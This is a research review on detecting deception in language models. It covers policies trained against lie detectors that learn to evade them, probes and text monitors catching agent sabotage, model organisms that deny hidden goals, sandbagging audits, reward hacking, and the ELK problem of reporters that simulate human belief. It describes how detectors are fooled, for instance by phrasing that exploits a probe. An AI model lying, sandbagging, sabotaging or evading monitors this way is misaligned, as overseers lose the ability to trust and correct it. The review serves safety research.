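| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
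| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original Llama model lied in about 22% of its replies on this dataset, typically when the prompt forced it to lie or the lie was innocuous. Training with the 95% detector therefore seems to have made the model more honest, even though the rewards favoured undetected lies. GPT-4o graded the replies and agreed with human labels 91% of the time, so the smaller rates are somewhat uncertain, but grading errors can't explain the difference between 8% and 93%.

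This detector caught about 91% of lies while flagging 1% of truthful replies. To catch more than 99% of lies, it had to flag over 10% of truthful replies, each of which would go unnecessarily to an expensive rater.

### How the lies got through

The evasion is clearest in the policy trained against the 57% detector. Almost all of its replies scored below the threshold, although the detector would have flagged more than half of the policy's lies if they had resembled those in the dataset. The scores came from the original Llama's activations, so the policy evaded the detector through its wording alone.

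The detector missed the lies because it made mistakes. In principle, it had enough information to recognise every lie in the dataset, since it read activations that the original model computed from the full prompt.

When Cundy and Gleave gave the detector several hand-edited replies to one test question, it responded mainly to whether the facts were right. It gave false replies, including one in Russian and one in verse, probabilities above 0.999 of being lies, and it gave a nearly identical reply with the facts corrected a probability close to zero. But it also responded somewhat to phrasing, and a false reply that they designed to exploit this scored only 0.07. GRPO training involved many thousands of attempts, any of which could have exposed a similar weakness.

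Many of the deceptive policy's replies scored below the detector's threshold but well above the truthful replies in the dataset. A lower threshold could have caught many of them, but with more false alarms. Scores just below the threshold are expected, because the scheme treats all scores below it alike and so gives the policy no incentive to lower them further.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) penalized Qwen3-4B during training based on a probe's score. They found that the model evaded the probe first by changing its text and later by shifting its representations. They measured evasion through the text using the original model's activations.

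### Why the detector's sensitivity matters so much

A less sensitive detector leaves more undetected lies in the training data. Across 58,500 pairs, a detector that catches 57% of lies misses about 25,000, while one that catches 95% misses about 2,900. The reward model has to learn from these examples how missed lies differ from caught ones.

Cundy and Gleave measured this with a second reward model trained directly on the three reward values. It almost always distinguished lies from truthful replies. But when the detector caught nearly all lies, the reward model recognised almost none of the undetected lies as undetected, compared with about 70% when the detector caught 60% of lies.

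Exploration also matters, because training can reinforce an undetected lie only if the policy produces one. Suppose the policy starts out lying in one reply out of five, and its lies are like those in the dataset. If the detector catches 57% of lies, about half of all groups of eight replies will contain at least one undetected lie, compared with about 8% if it catches 95%.

Neither effect fully explains how abruptly the results change. When the detector's true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the second reward model's ability to recognise undetected lies rose only from 35% to 55%, yet the policy's rate of lying jumped from about 25% to about 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's improvement alone could cause this jump. A tipping point in the rewards may partly explain it. If this reward model assigns a lie probability p of being undetected, the lie earns 2p − (1 − p), or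 3p − 1, which exceeds the truth's reward of 1 when p is above two thirds. Training discourages lies below that threshold but keeps reinforcing those above it, until the policy produces little else.

With the second, more accurate reward model, the detector had to catch more than about 75% of lies before the policies became honest, compared with about 60% for the ordinary one. A reward model that imitates the raters more closely also learns more accurately which lies the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn these blind spots, which would raise the required detection rate further. But detectors also improved with model size, from an AUROC of 0.981 at 1 billion parameters to 0.995 at 70 billion. In Cundy and Gleave's GRPO runs with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, size had no clear effect on lying.

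A cheaper variant of the method skips the expert review, so truthful replies the detector wrongly flags also earn −1. In preliminary runs, it gave similar results with detectors that caught up to 90% of lies. Above 90%, where false alarms become common, lying increased again. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the false alarms gave the reward model more information about the detector.

### Less exploration and a stronger KL penalty

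*Avoiding AI Deception* reports that DPO led to far less deception, with rates under 25% for realistic detectors and no higher than 65% even for weak ones. The rate rose gradually as detectors became less sensitive.

For comparison, a policy that simply lied as often as the raters prefer lies would lie about 23% of the time with a detector that catches 82% of lies. The DPO policy trained with such a detector lied in 15% of its replies. It seems to have learned some of the general preference for lies without learning to tailor them to the detector. Its relative honesty therefore comes from DPO being a weaker optimizer in this setting. A developer who chose DPO for this reason would usually get a worse model than on-policy methods produce.

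For GRPO, the KL penalty made a large difference when the detector was mediocre, catching about 68% of lies. Raising the penalty's coefficient β from 0 to 0.5 reduced deception from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of replies were undetected lies, and at the lowest values of β the replies became repetitive and formulaic.

The penalty's effect on the optimal policy may explain this. At the optimum, the odds of one reply against another are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in reward. An undetected lie earns 1 point more than the truth, so the multiplier is about 7.4 with β at 0.5 and about 22,000 with the study's default of 0.1. If the reference model tells undetected lies 5% of the time and the truth otherwise, the optimal policy tells undetected lies about 28% of the time with β at 0.5 and almost always with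 β at 0.1. Actual training only roughly reaches this optimum, but the calculation shows that the penalty has to be large compared with the gain from lying and has to pull towards a model that is already honest.

The penalty mattered much less with a detector that caught about 91% of lies, probably because the reward model had not learned to recognise undetected lies. The penalty made no significant difference for DPO. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, off-policy training, a strong penalty for diverging from a trusted model, and a held-out detector to check for evasion. They are unsure whether the penalty is practical for the largest models, since developers of reasoning models have been using smaller and smaller coefficients.

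### Why the two experiments came out differently

The lie-detector study and RLFR differ in how they reward falsehoods that the reader misses. In the lie-detector study, an undetected lie received twice the reward of the truth, so a policy that maximized reward would lie whenever the detector would miss it. In RLFR, a false correction that the probe scores highly gets no more reward than a true one that scores well, so a policy that can identify the right answer gains nothing by giving a wrong one.

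That advantage shrinks when the policy can't produce the correct answer. An honest retraction earns at most about 0.62, while a made-up correction can earn 0.95 if the correction probe accepts it. RLFR therefore created some incentive to make up corrections. By Gemini's grading, however, the policy fixed or retracted a growing share of its errors during training, with most of the improvement by step 300. If the policy had mainly learned to make up corrections, that share would have stayed flat or fallen while the probe's scores rose. Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes, so neither the probes nor the grading would detect a type of error that Gemini consistently misses. The team checked more than 500 examples from the labelling pipeline by hand, which makes a large undetected problem less likely.

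Using a continuous score as the reward may also have helped. RLFR rewarded the model with the probe's estimated probability, so a dubious correction that scored 0.4 earned less than a sound one that scored 0.9. The lie-detector study applied a threshold instead, so a lie that scored just below it counted as fully undetected.

A strong KL penalty is a less likely explanation for RLFR's success. The penalty's coefficient was 0.02, though this is hard to compare with the other study's coefficient because the rewards differ. The team also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 192 steps, so the penalty slowed the policy's movement but did not tie it permanently to the original Gemma.

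The experiments can't show how much each factor contributed because they also used different models and tasks, and only the lie-detector study had a reward model between the detector and the policy. Neither paper reports a run that changes only the incentive. A direct test would be to repeat the lie-detector study with undetected lies rewarded no more than the truth. If the policies trained with the 57% detector then stayed honest, the extra reward for undetected lies would be the main cause of the evasion.

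The lie-detector study is probably the better guide for developers, because human approval is part of the reward in ordinary training. If the water company trains its policy on a frozen probe's score together with ratings from managers who like clean reports, a report that omits a bearing fault gets a higher reward whenever the probe misses the omission. Freezing the probe does not remove that incentive.

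## What the policy's own activations reveal about deception

Training can change a readout of the policy's own activations, so the readout is useful only if it reveals something that the text does not. The cleanest way to measure this is to compare the scores of a probe and a text reader on the same transcripts, using models that were not trained against a probe.

In the largest such comparison so far, the best probes ranked sabotage only slightly better than the best text monitors did, but for one model they caught far more of it at a low false positive rate. The probes succeeded most clearly on denials that were lies for one model and true for another, though the model's output probabilities were about as informative in that case.

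### Four targets under one name

"Deception" can mean at least four things to someone labelling data for a probe. The simplest is falsehood, which depends only on the text and the world. "Pump 3 ran normally" is false whether or not the policy had the temperature reading. A stricter label requires the policy to believe that the statement is false. A third label is the intention to mislead, which doesn't require a false sentence, since a report can mislead the manager by mentioning only pumps 1 and 2. The fourth is deception as a topic. An honest summary of a fraud inquiry describes lies and cover-ups, and a probe fitted to stories about liars may respond to it.

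Much recent work tries to detect whether a model believes what it says. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) define a knowing falsehood as a statement the model believes to be false. They exclude misleading but true statements and don't try to detect intent. Anthropic points out on its Alignment Science Blog that a lie detector scores only assertions, while a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. Even a perfect detector of knowing falsehoods would therefore not flag a pumping station report that says nothing false but omits a bearing fault.

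Hollinsworth and colleagues also distinguish falsehoods by where the evidence lies. A contextual falsehood contradicts something earlier in the transcript, such as a tool result. Labeling an introspective falsehood requires knowing something about the model, because the transcript isn't enough to tell whether the statement is false. A capable frozen reader with the whole transcript can in principle catch every contextual falsehood, so introspective falsehoods are the better test of whether activations add information.

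### Probes and text monitors on the same transcripts

Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI trained their probes on about 153,000 of the 163,016 transcripts in their FIBS dataset. Nearly all of the transcripts came from models other than the ones they probed. In a typical example, they took a conversation containing an answer known to be true or false and added the question "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of yes or no. The reply is honest or dishonest regardless of which model reads the conversation.

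The probes were tested on AI agents working with software tools. In some runs the agent had only an ordinary task, and in others it was also told to carry out a hidden side task that the user had not requested. The runs came from two test sets, with 700 from SHADE-Arena and 3,140 from BashArena. A judge model labelled each step. Steps from the start of the side task onwards counted as sabotage, and all other steps, including those in ordinary runs, counted as honest.

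After each step, the program inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and supplied the answer itself. The probe scored the activations once with "Yes" and once with "No", and the final score was the difference between the two. Taking the difference cancels out anything that raises both scores equally. The text monitors were language models that read the agent's actions and rated how suspicious each step was on a scale from 0 to 100.

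The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor. On BashArena the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap was much wider at a false positive rate of 1%. For the largest Qwen model (397 billion parameters), one type of probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than the Kimi K3 text monitor.

A small difference in AUROC can correspond to a large difference in how much sabotage a detector catches at a low false positive rate. Suppose there are 1,000 honest steps and 100 sabotage steps, and a detector ranks 70 of the sabotage steps above everything else. If 20 honest steps outrank the remaining 30, the AUROC is 0.994, and the detector catches 70% of the sabotage at a false positive rate of 1%. If only 10 honest steps outrank those 30, the AUROC rises to 0.997, but the detector catches all of the sabotage at the same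 false positive rate. A company that monitors millions of steps needs to keep false alarms rare, so the catch rate at a low false positive rate is more useful to it than AUROC.

The probes had an advantage in this comparison because the text monitors did not receive the agent's system prompt or reasoning, whereas the agent's activations depend on everything in its context, including the instruction to pursue the side task. The result isn't simply a leak of that instruction, since a probe that detected only the instruction would also have flagged the steps before the sabotage began, which counted as honest. But some of the probes' lead probably comes from the extra context, and a probe on a frozen copy with the same context would have benefited too. The strongest commercial models also did poorly as monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests.

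The probes match or beat a large text monitor, and their main practical advantage may be that they add very little computation. They need a capable model, since every type of probe did far worse on the smallest model of each family. Probe design mattered for the largest agents. On Kimi K3, probes that combined many tokens and layers reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for an ensemble of linear probes.

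### The same denial from two models

Hollinsworth and colleagues then studied falsehoods that the transcript can't reveal. They used eight model organisms, which are models trained to have a particular fault so that researchers can study it. All eight were versions of Qwen3.6-27B that pursue a hidden goal and deny it when asked. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute had built seven of them for *Did you lie?*, a study of lie detectors. One of the seven makes up academic citations when it answers questions about AI safety.

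In the clearest test, two model organisms each denied having a particular goal, which only one of them had. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a reader without access to the models had almost no evidence for telling the lies from the honest denials. A probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies while flagging 3% of the honest denials.

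The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight organisms, just over 0.8 for two that conceal a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately does badly at mathematics. These are good results for lies that an outside reader could hardly detect. However, the researchers kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's reasoning, and lies that leave no trace there may be harder for probes to detect as well.

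A simpler method did about as well as the axial probe, a small network that combines activations from many tokens and layers. After the denial, the researchers asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities the model gave to "No" and "Yes". The median AUROC over the eight organisms was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. Suppose a model gives "No" a probability of 1% after an honest denial and 5% after a lie. It will almost always answer "Yes" in both cases, so one sampled reply reveals little, but the probability of "No" is five times as high after the lie. This method doesn't require a probe, but it does require running the policy, and training can change these probabilities just as it can change activations.

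For the eighth organism, the probe's performance depended heavily on context. When the system prompt marks a user as an enterprise customer, this model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs, and denies doing so. For free users it behaves normally. The probe's AUROC was 0.997 on the enterprise tier but 0.75 on the free tier, where it caught only 2% of the denials at a false positive rate of 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when the free tier is active. An auditor who questioned this model only as a free user would learn almost nothing about Bird Labs from the probe.

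Two further tests didn't need specially trained models. In one, the researchers selected multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it a hint pointing to another answer. Probes could be used to detect whether the model's answer changed, with near-perfect scores for Qwen models of 9 billion parameters or more, but so could the model's output probabilities.

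The other test used questions on which Chinese models often repeat the government's position. On every model except the smallest, all the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98. These scores are limited evidence of hidden knowledge, because the labels don't show whether the model believed its false answers to be false. Claude Haiku 4.5 assigned the labels by reading the answers, so a text reader with the right facts could also have told the true answers from the false ones.

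### Weaker results on trained liars

Cooney and colleagues had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion a few months earlier. They first compared detectors on 31 open models instructed to lie about trivia questions, and found that detectors did better on more capable models. They then tested 13 model organisms that had learned to lie through training, including those that Hollinsworth and colleagues later used.

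Cooney and colleagues tested two linear probes, each reading a single layer. One averaged its scores over the model's reply. The other, called Did-You-Lie, read the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer to a follow-up question about whether it had lied. A third detector used the model's output probabilities on 50 unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of lies and honest replies correctly identified, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

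| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe averaged over the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Output probabilities, unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe's AUROC of 0.75 means it still ranked most lies above most honest replies. Its threshold was the bigger problem. The team had set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies. If the first probe also flagged 1% of the organisms' honest replies, its balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean it caught only about 5% of the lies.

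To check whether training had made lies harder to detect in the gender organisms, the researchers gave the original model the same secret through a system prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on this prompted version. This suggests that fine-tuning caused the probe's decline, since the lies were otherwise similar. The other two detectors did poorly even on the prompted version.

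GPT-5.5 Pro, a frozen reader given both the replies and the reasoning, did best on the trained liars, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues kept only the cases in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, which favours any reader that sees the reasoning. The result supports giving a frozen reader the policy's reasoning where it exists. It doesn't show how well the reader would do against a policy that keeps its plans out of the reasoning.

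The newer probes from FAR.AI did much better on largely the same organisms. They were trained on a larger and more varied dataset and used activations from six layers. Cooney and colleagues had suggested using more than one layer. The two studies used different questions and somewhat different selections of lies, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the probes. Still, the earlier probes now seem more likely to have failed because they were too simple than because the activations lacked the information.

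### Models that underperform on purpose

A model can also deceive its developers by hiding how capable it is, which researchers call sandbagging. An evaluator who sees wrong answers must then decide whether the model could have given the right ones.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team, which didn't know the password, had to identify those two. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and ran linear deception probes on the models' activations.

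The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly in the first round. They assigned a 25% probability of sandbagging to Cedar, one of the two sandbagging models, and more than 90% to each of the three honest models. They reported that Cedar was the only model they would deploy.

The probes had pointed towards the right answer on Cedar. Their scores were higher for Cedar than for the honest reference model on many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent rise. In later analysis, the scores fell when the password unlocked Cedar's full ability. This difference remained after the researchers controlled for whether each answer was right, so the probes weren't simply detecting mistakes. This is good evidence that the probes picked up information the auditors had failed to get from the transcripts.

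The auditors had reasons not to trust the probe results. The probes also responded to double negatives, which one honest model used constantly, and they failed to identify Oak, the other sandbagging model. Even on Cedar, scores at tic-tac-toe oddly tended to be higher when the model played correctly than when it blundered. The auditors had tested the probes on models instructed to underperform, but couldn't be sure that the probes were detecting the same thing in the models they were auditing.

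In the second round, the auditors fine-tuned Cedar on a single correct solution. Its performance jumped on several tests, and their estimate rose to 96%. Changing the model's behaviour gave them more convincing evidence than the probes had, although the same method also improved some honest models.

Text-based detectors of deception can also fail. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a sandbagging detector that reads numerical representations of the text. It caught 89% of cases when the honest and deceptive answers came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when both came from the same model, because it had learned to recognize which model wrote the text. They also found that a language model acting as a monitor tended to confuse wrong answers with suspicious ones.

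### Adding probe scores to a text monitor

A developer can use both a model's text and its activations to detect deception. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same transcripts with and without probe scores. The difference in its performance estimates how much the probe helps a monitor that can already read the text.

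The experiments used five datasets, including role-play, insider trading and deliberate underperformance. The probe's scores generally helped the monitor, but the paper describes the gains as "weak but encouraging". On code with hidden backdoors, the monitor did better when it ignored the probe.

Parrack and colleagues report that, averaged over the datasets, the best way of using the probe alone had an AUROC of 0.94 and caught 97% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. The false positive rate was measured on separate control data, not on the honest responses used for the AUROC. If both had used the same honest responses, the AUROC would have been at least 0.96. The probe must therefore have flagged more than 1% of the honest responses in the test scenarios, so a company that set its threshold on ordinary conversations could get more false alarms than it expected.

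Averaging the probe's score over every token in the response worked best, and methods that used a single token did worse. Parrack and colleagues found that the probes were good at detecting a deceptive response but poor at identifying the deceptive statement in it. Averaging can also hide a short lie in a long response. If the tokens of a lie score 0.9 and all others score 0.1, a response in which the lie takes up a tenth of the tokens averages only 0.18. Using the highest token score avoids this, but then one stray high score can cause a false positive.

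The choice of tokens can reverse a result. In a small test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a researcher used probes fitted to role-play to detect deliberate underperformance. The AUROC was 0.22 when the researcher averaged activations over the whole response, so honest answers usually scored higher than deceptive ones. It was 0.58 with only the last four tokens. Replacing each response with a standard sentence raised the whole-response AUROC and lowered the four-token one. An AUROC therefore means little unless the report also states which tokens were used.

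### When the output already gives the answer

A probe can be accurate without catching anything a simpler check would miss. In a small 2026 experiment, a model with half a billion parameters learned to exploit a faulty arithmetic checker by copying a wrong number from its prompt. A linear probe detected this with an AUROC of 0.998, but a program that compared the answer with the number in the prompt caught every case. The probe did little better than guessing before the model started writing, when a warning would have been most useful.

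The experimenter then changed the checker to require several lines of working, hoping the model would learn to disguise the trick. Instead, it learned to do the arithmetic honestly. This was one tiny model on one task, but it illustrates a difficulty for research on probes, which is that the cheating easiest to produce in an experiment is often also the easiest to see in the output.

The same problem can come from the labels, where it is easier to miss. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on examples of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the developer wanted. They built a detector from the models' activations and scored it against GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers. Because those judgments were treated as correct, the detector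 could not have scored better than GPT-4o, even if it had found something GPT-4o missed. It may still have an advantage in speed, because it can respond while the model is still writing.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reviews several comparisons and concludes that access to activations helps less than researchers had hoped when the transcript is enough to determine the answer. In one comparison, AuditBench, which used 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, tools that only questioned the models did better than tools that read their activations. The review also cites a study of seven kinds of lie in which every detector did worst on lies that the transcript alone could not reveal. Probes would be most valuable for these lies, and the results from FAR.AI are the main evidence that better probes can detect them.

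### A model's own activations against another model's

A probe differs from a text monitor in two ways, since it reads activations and learns from labelled examples. Ashuach and colleagues avoided this confound by fitting the same kind of probe to each model's activations. Where another model's activations work equally well, a frozen reader could replace the policy readout.

On factual questions where the models disagreed, the reported advantage of about 5% for a model's own activations means that the probe closed about 5% of the remaining gap to a perfect score. In a version of the test that added a 32-billion-parameter model as an outside reader, the corresponding AUROC gain for the three smaller models was only about 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers.

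The advantage was absent in the early layers, appeared roughly a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, and then grew. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a model retrieves its own memories of facts at this depth. Early layers mostly encode the question, which any model can read. In mathematics, no layer gave a consistent advantage, which fits the idea that a problem's difficulty depends more on the problem than on the model.

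Other researchers have looked for private knowledge in what models write about themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compares a model's explanation of its answer with explanations by models from other families that gave the same answer. The model's own explanations were better for predicting its behaviour in other cases. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage in two 8-billion-parameter models trained to predict their own behaviour. When both were trained on the same data, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

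These findings are compatible, because a model may encode information about itself that it doesn't learn to use when predicting its own behaviour. A frozen reader can also use whatever the policy's explanations reveal, since they are text, as long as they are honest. So for ordinary mistakes, the policy's activations seem to hold little that an outside model can't infer. The two organisms that made the same denial are a different case, because the relevant fact came from one model's own training and nothing would have led another model to encode it.

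### Obtaining true examples of lies

All of these numbers depend on labels for what the model believes, which nobody can check directly. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. The context may state the fact clearly, the model may give a different answer once the pressure to lie is gone, or its training may have required it to learn the fact. Each is reasonable, but the last two are indirect, because they show what the model can express or has learned in other circumstances rather than what it believed when it made the statement.

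For the organism that does badly at mathematics, the probe's AUROC on denials was 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that without the example, the model may not have believed that it was underperforming, in which case the probe was right not to flag the denials. Alternatively, the model was lying and the probe missed it. Their additional tests favour the first explanation, but those tests relied partly on another tool that interprets activations, which could miss the same lies.

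Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of earlier model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A model trained to say that the sky is green might be lying, might believe it, or might just have learned a response. To test their own model organisms, which involve the user's gender, they used tasks where the belief mattered indirectly, such as translating a sentence into French with verb endings that match the user's gender. The newer version used the intended gender in 78% of cases, which suggests a real but incomplete belief. They also point out that proving a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can test detectors only on lies that some method can catch.

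Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a model instructed to play a dishonest character may be following instructions in a story, with no intention of misleading anyone. They add that a prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes. A probe that does well on role-play may therefore be detecting fiction about liars rather than deception by the model itself. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found that a single general probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by up to 0.108. This suggests that the examples grouped under "deception" don't all share one pattern in the activations.

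Intention is harder to label than belief. Smith and colleagues compare a poker player's bluff with a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. Both create a false belief, but only the poker player acts because of what the opponent will think. An observer can distinguish them by changing what the other party knows. A dog that keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it is probably acting out of habit.

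The water company could try the same with its policy. If the policy still leaves out the bearing fault when the company tells it that the manager has already read the log, it has probably just learned to write clean reports. If it leaves out the fault only when the manager has no way to check, an intention to mislead becomes more plausible. The company would need many reports labelled this way, from the policy's behaviour, before it could fit a probe for intention.

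## The eliciting-latent-knowledge problem: why access to activations is not enough

A researcher needs examples with known answers to fit a probe. But probes would be most useful where nobody knows the answer, and a probe that is right on every known example can still be wrong there. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), posed this as a research problem, known as ELK. The report considers about ten training methods and finds a way each could fail. In experiments since then, simple probes fitted on easy questions have often worked on hard ones, but no method has done so reliably.

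### The vault and the tampered camera

The report describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The AI's main component is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure tries many sequences, and the system carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

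Some action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video shows a safe diamond, so people approve the plan. But the predictor could hardly have predicted the video correctly without representing the tampering somewhere in its activations. Christiano and colleagues want to extract this information by asking questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

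They add a reporter, a component trained to answer questions from the predictor's internal state. The training answers come from people, so they can cover only cases that people are sure about. For example, a developer might let a weak AI operate the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. The developer hopes the reporter will also answer honestly about plans that people can't judge.

### Two reporters with the same training score

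This training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. Suppose the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The direct translator finds the points that contain the diamond and reports which of these descriptions fits. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, infers what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that belief.

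In the training cases people can tell what happened, so their beliefs are true and both reporters give the same answers. When people can't see the tampering, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe. Labelling mistakes can favour the human simulator during training. If people mislabel 10 of 10,000 cases in a predictable way, the human simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 9,990.

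Two activations are enough to show the problem. Suppose the first is 1 when the diamond is in the vault, and the second is 1 when the diamond appears on camera.

| Situation | Activations | Probe with weights (1, 0) | Probe with weights (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, camera working | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Diamond stolen, camera working | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Diamond stolen, camera tampered with | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

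If only the top two rows appear in training, the probes are equally good. Which one a fitting procedure comes closer to depends on how strongly the network encodes each fact. Logistic regression, a common way to fit a linear probe, usually includes a penalty on large weights. With that penalty, it gives the two numbers equal weight because they are always equal in training, and the tampered case falls exactly on the boundary between "safe" and "stolen". If the network instead encodes the camera fact as 0 or 3, the weights come out in the ratio 1 to 3. With weights of 1 and 3, a safe diamond scores 10, an openly stolen one scores 0, and the tampered case scores 9, so the probe classifies the diamond as safe even though the training labels were all correct and the network encoded the theft.

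Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that the direct translator is more natural to learn, and they don't claim that real networks will usually learn the human simulator. But they want a method that works however the predictor represents the world, so they reject a method if they can find a single coherent story in which it fails. Christiano put the chance that a method meeting this standard exists at perhaps 50%.

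### Where the two kinds of reader stand

Here the predictor corresponds to the policy, and the predicted video is its output. A frozen reader that receives only the video can't detect tampering that leaves no trace there, because its score can't contain more information than the video does. The action sequence would help only if the reader could interpret the actions about as well as the predictor does. A judge model that has learned less than the predictor has much the same limitation as a person watching the screen.

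A policy readout receives the activations that encode the theft, so it has the input it needs. Its training may still select the human simulator, which doesn't use that extra information. The company would then learn only what a person watching the video would have concluded.

Fitting the reporter on a frozen copy of the predictor wouldn't help, because the problem comes from the labels. In ELK, the readout has learned the wrong function of sound activations. Corruption by training is a different failure, in which an initially correct readout can become wrong because training changes the activations it reads. In the table, the probe with weights (0, 1) has learned the wrong function, while the probe with weights (1, 0) is correct but could still fail if further training changed how the network encodes the diamond.

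The two failures need different remedies. Freezing the network keeps its activations from changing but doesn't correct a probe that has learned the wrong function. If the developer later learned the truth about some tampered cases, refitting the probe on them could correct the function. Refitting also helps when the activations have changed, if they still encode the fact somewhere.

### Training the predictor and the reporter together

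The report allows a developer to train the predictor first and the reporter afterwards, or to train both with one combined loss, as long as the predictions stay about as accurate. In an appendix on weight-sharing, Christiano and colleagues write that a jointly trained reporter would almost inevitably reuse the predictor's model of human behaviour. A good predictor needs such a model anyway, so much of what the human simulator needs would already be there. They don't make this their main counterexample, because a reporter could also learn to simulate people by itself, so blocking the reuse would not be enough to rule out a human simulator.

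The appendix is about which function the reporter learns. Joint training also lets the reporter's loss change the weights that produce the activations, so the reporter could learn the wrong function while the activations lose the information it needs. In the vault example, the prediction task offers some protection against losing this information, because the predictor has to represent the theft to predict the video, for instance if a fake screen in front of the camera later rips. A policy that writes pumping station reports may have less protection. If its reward never depends on representing the hot bearing, training could weaken that representation without lowering the reward.

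### Looking for an earlier answer

One remedy is to collect labels for harder cases. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result, since the operator knows what the trick was. Training on these labels would penalise a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates an ideally careful viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would still miss tampering that relies on physics no person knows.

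Christiano and colleagues therefore also looked for differences in how the two reporters compute their answers. The predictor generates the video last, after predicting what happens in the room. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has represented the theft, but the human simulator needs the finished video. A developer could use this difference to favour the direct translator by penalising the reporter for all the computation behind its answer, including the predictor's computation up to the activations the reporter reads.

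In the counterexample, a careful robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and he will go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. After the tampering, it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether he will steal it. A reporter can therefore save computation by answering "safe" as soon as it is clear either that the diamond will be there or that people will think it is. In training the two always coincide, so the shortcut gives correct answers and earns a lower penalty, but it gives the wrong answer when the robber steals the diamond.

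### A reporter that rolls dice

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to propose methods. It received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 for 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions (*ELK prize results*, 2022).

Several proposals started from the fact that two different situations can produce the same video. The human simulator must give the same answer in both, but the direct translator can tell them apart. So a developer could reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state even when the video stays the same.

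A bad reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's activations to seed a random number generator. It estimates how likely a person watching the video would consider each possible explanation, uses the seed to pick one at random, and answers as if that explanation were true.

Suppose 100 different internal states lead to the same video, and the diamond is gone in 50 of them. A person watching the video would think theft 10% likely. The seeded reporter, choosing at random with that probability, says "stolen" in about 5 of the 50 cases with a theft and about 5 of the 50 without one. Its answers depend on the activations but carry no information about the diamond. Training doesn't expose this because people are nearly certain in the labelled cases, so the random choice almost always gives the expected answer. The random choice adds little complexity, so if simulating a person is simpler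 than translating, the seeded version is also simpler than translating.

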